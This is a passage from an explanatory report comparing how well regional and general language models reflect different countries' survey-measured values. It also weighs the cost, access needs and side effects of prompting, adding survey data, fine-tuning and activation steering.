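The evidence so far gives little support for the idea that a company can avoid this work by choosing a model built in the country it is interested in. Bielik matched Chinese people better than it matched Slovaks, the Arabic model Jais forecast Arab survey answers worse than general models did, and Chinese models fitted American values better than Chinese values. There are exceptions, such as AceGPTv2, which recognized Arab dishes better than Western ones in Arabic text.

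Yao and colleagues also tested regional models and models fine-tuned on cultural data against their questionnaire results from four Asian countries. Naming the culture in the prompt helped these models too, but their answers were still further from the community's than the answers of a random sample of its members. In nearly all cases, the simulated answers were closer to what people thought their community valued than to what they themselves valued.

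Few local models appear in these studies, and several are small. A fairer test would compare each with the model it started from, or with a general model of the same size. Survey answers also do not measure fluency or knowledge of local institutions, which may be better reasons to choose a local model.

### Cost, access and side effects

The methods differ most in who can use them:

| Method | Who can use it | What it requires | Known side effects |
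|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country | Any user | One sentence | Less accurate answers for some countries, especially those close to the default |
| Survey results in the prompt | Any user who has the results | Related survey data and a longer prompt | Less accurate answers for some countries |
| Fine-tuning | Someone with access to the parameters | Training examples, a graphics processor and technical skill | Changes for countries outside the training data, and sometimes small losses in other abilities |
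| Steering | Someone with access to the internal activity | Paired examples, technical skill and a search for the right layers and strength | Unwanted changes in other values, and lower accuracy |

A technically skilled user can apply all of these methods to an open-weight model. Only the company that runs a closed model can steer it, and customers can fine-tune it only if the company offers that service. Adding culture labels to training data also requires control over training. An ordinary user can still benefit if someone publishes a fine-tuned model or builds retrieval into an app.

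Bielik's adapter took less than 15 minutes to train, but training is only part of the work. The researchers discovered the harm to Chinese answers only because they tested groups they had not trained on. A developer who serves many countries would have to repeat such tests for each country after every change. The results for fine-tuning and steering also come from models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, so they may not apply to today's leading models.

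The evidence for prompting covers far more countries and includes recent leading models. The best evidence for adding survey results also comes from a leading model, but mostly from American polls. A user with related survey results for another country can check whether they help by asking the model to predict a known result left out of the prompt, once with the other results included and once without them.
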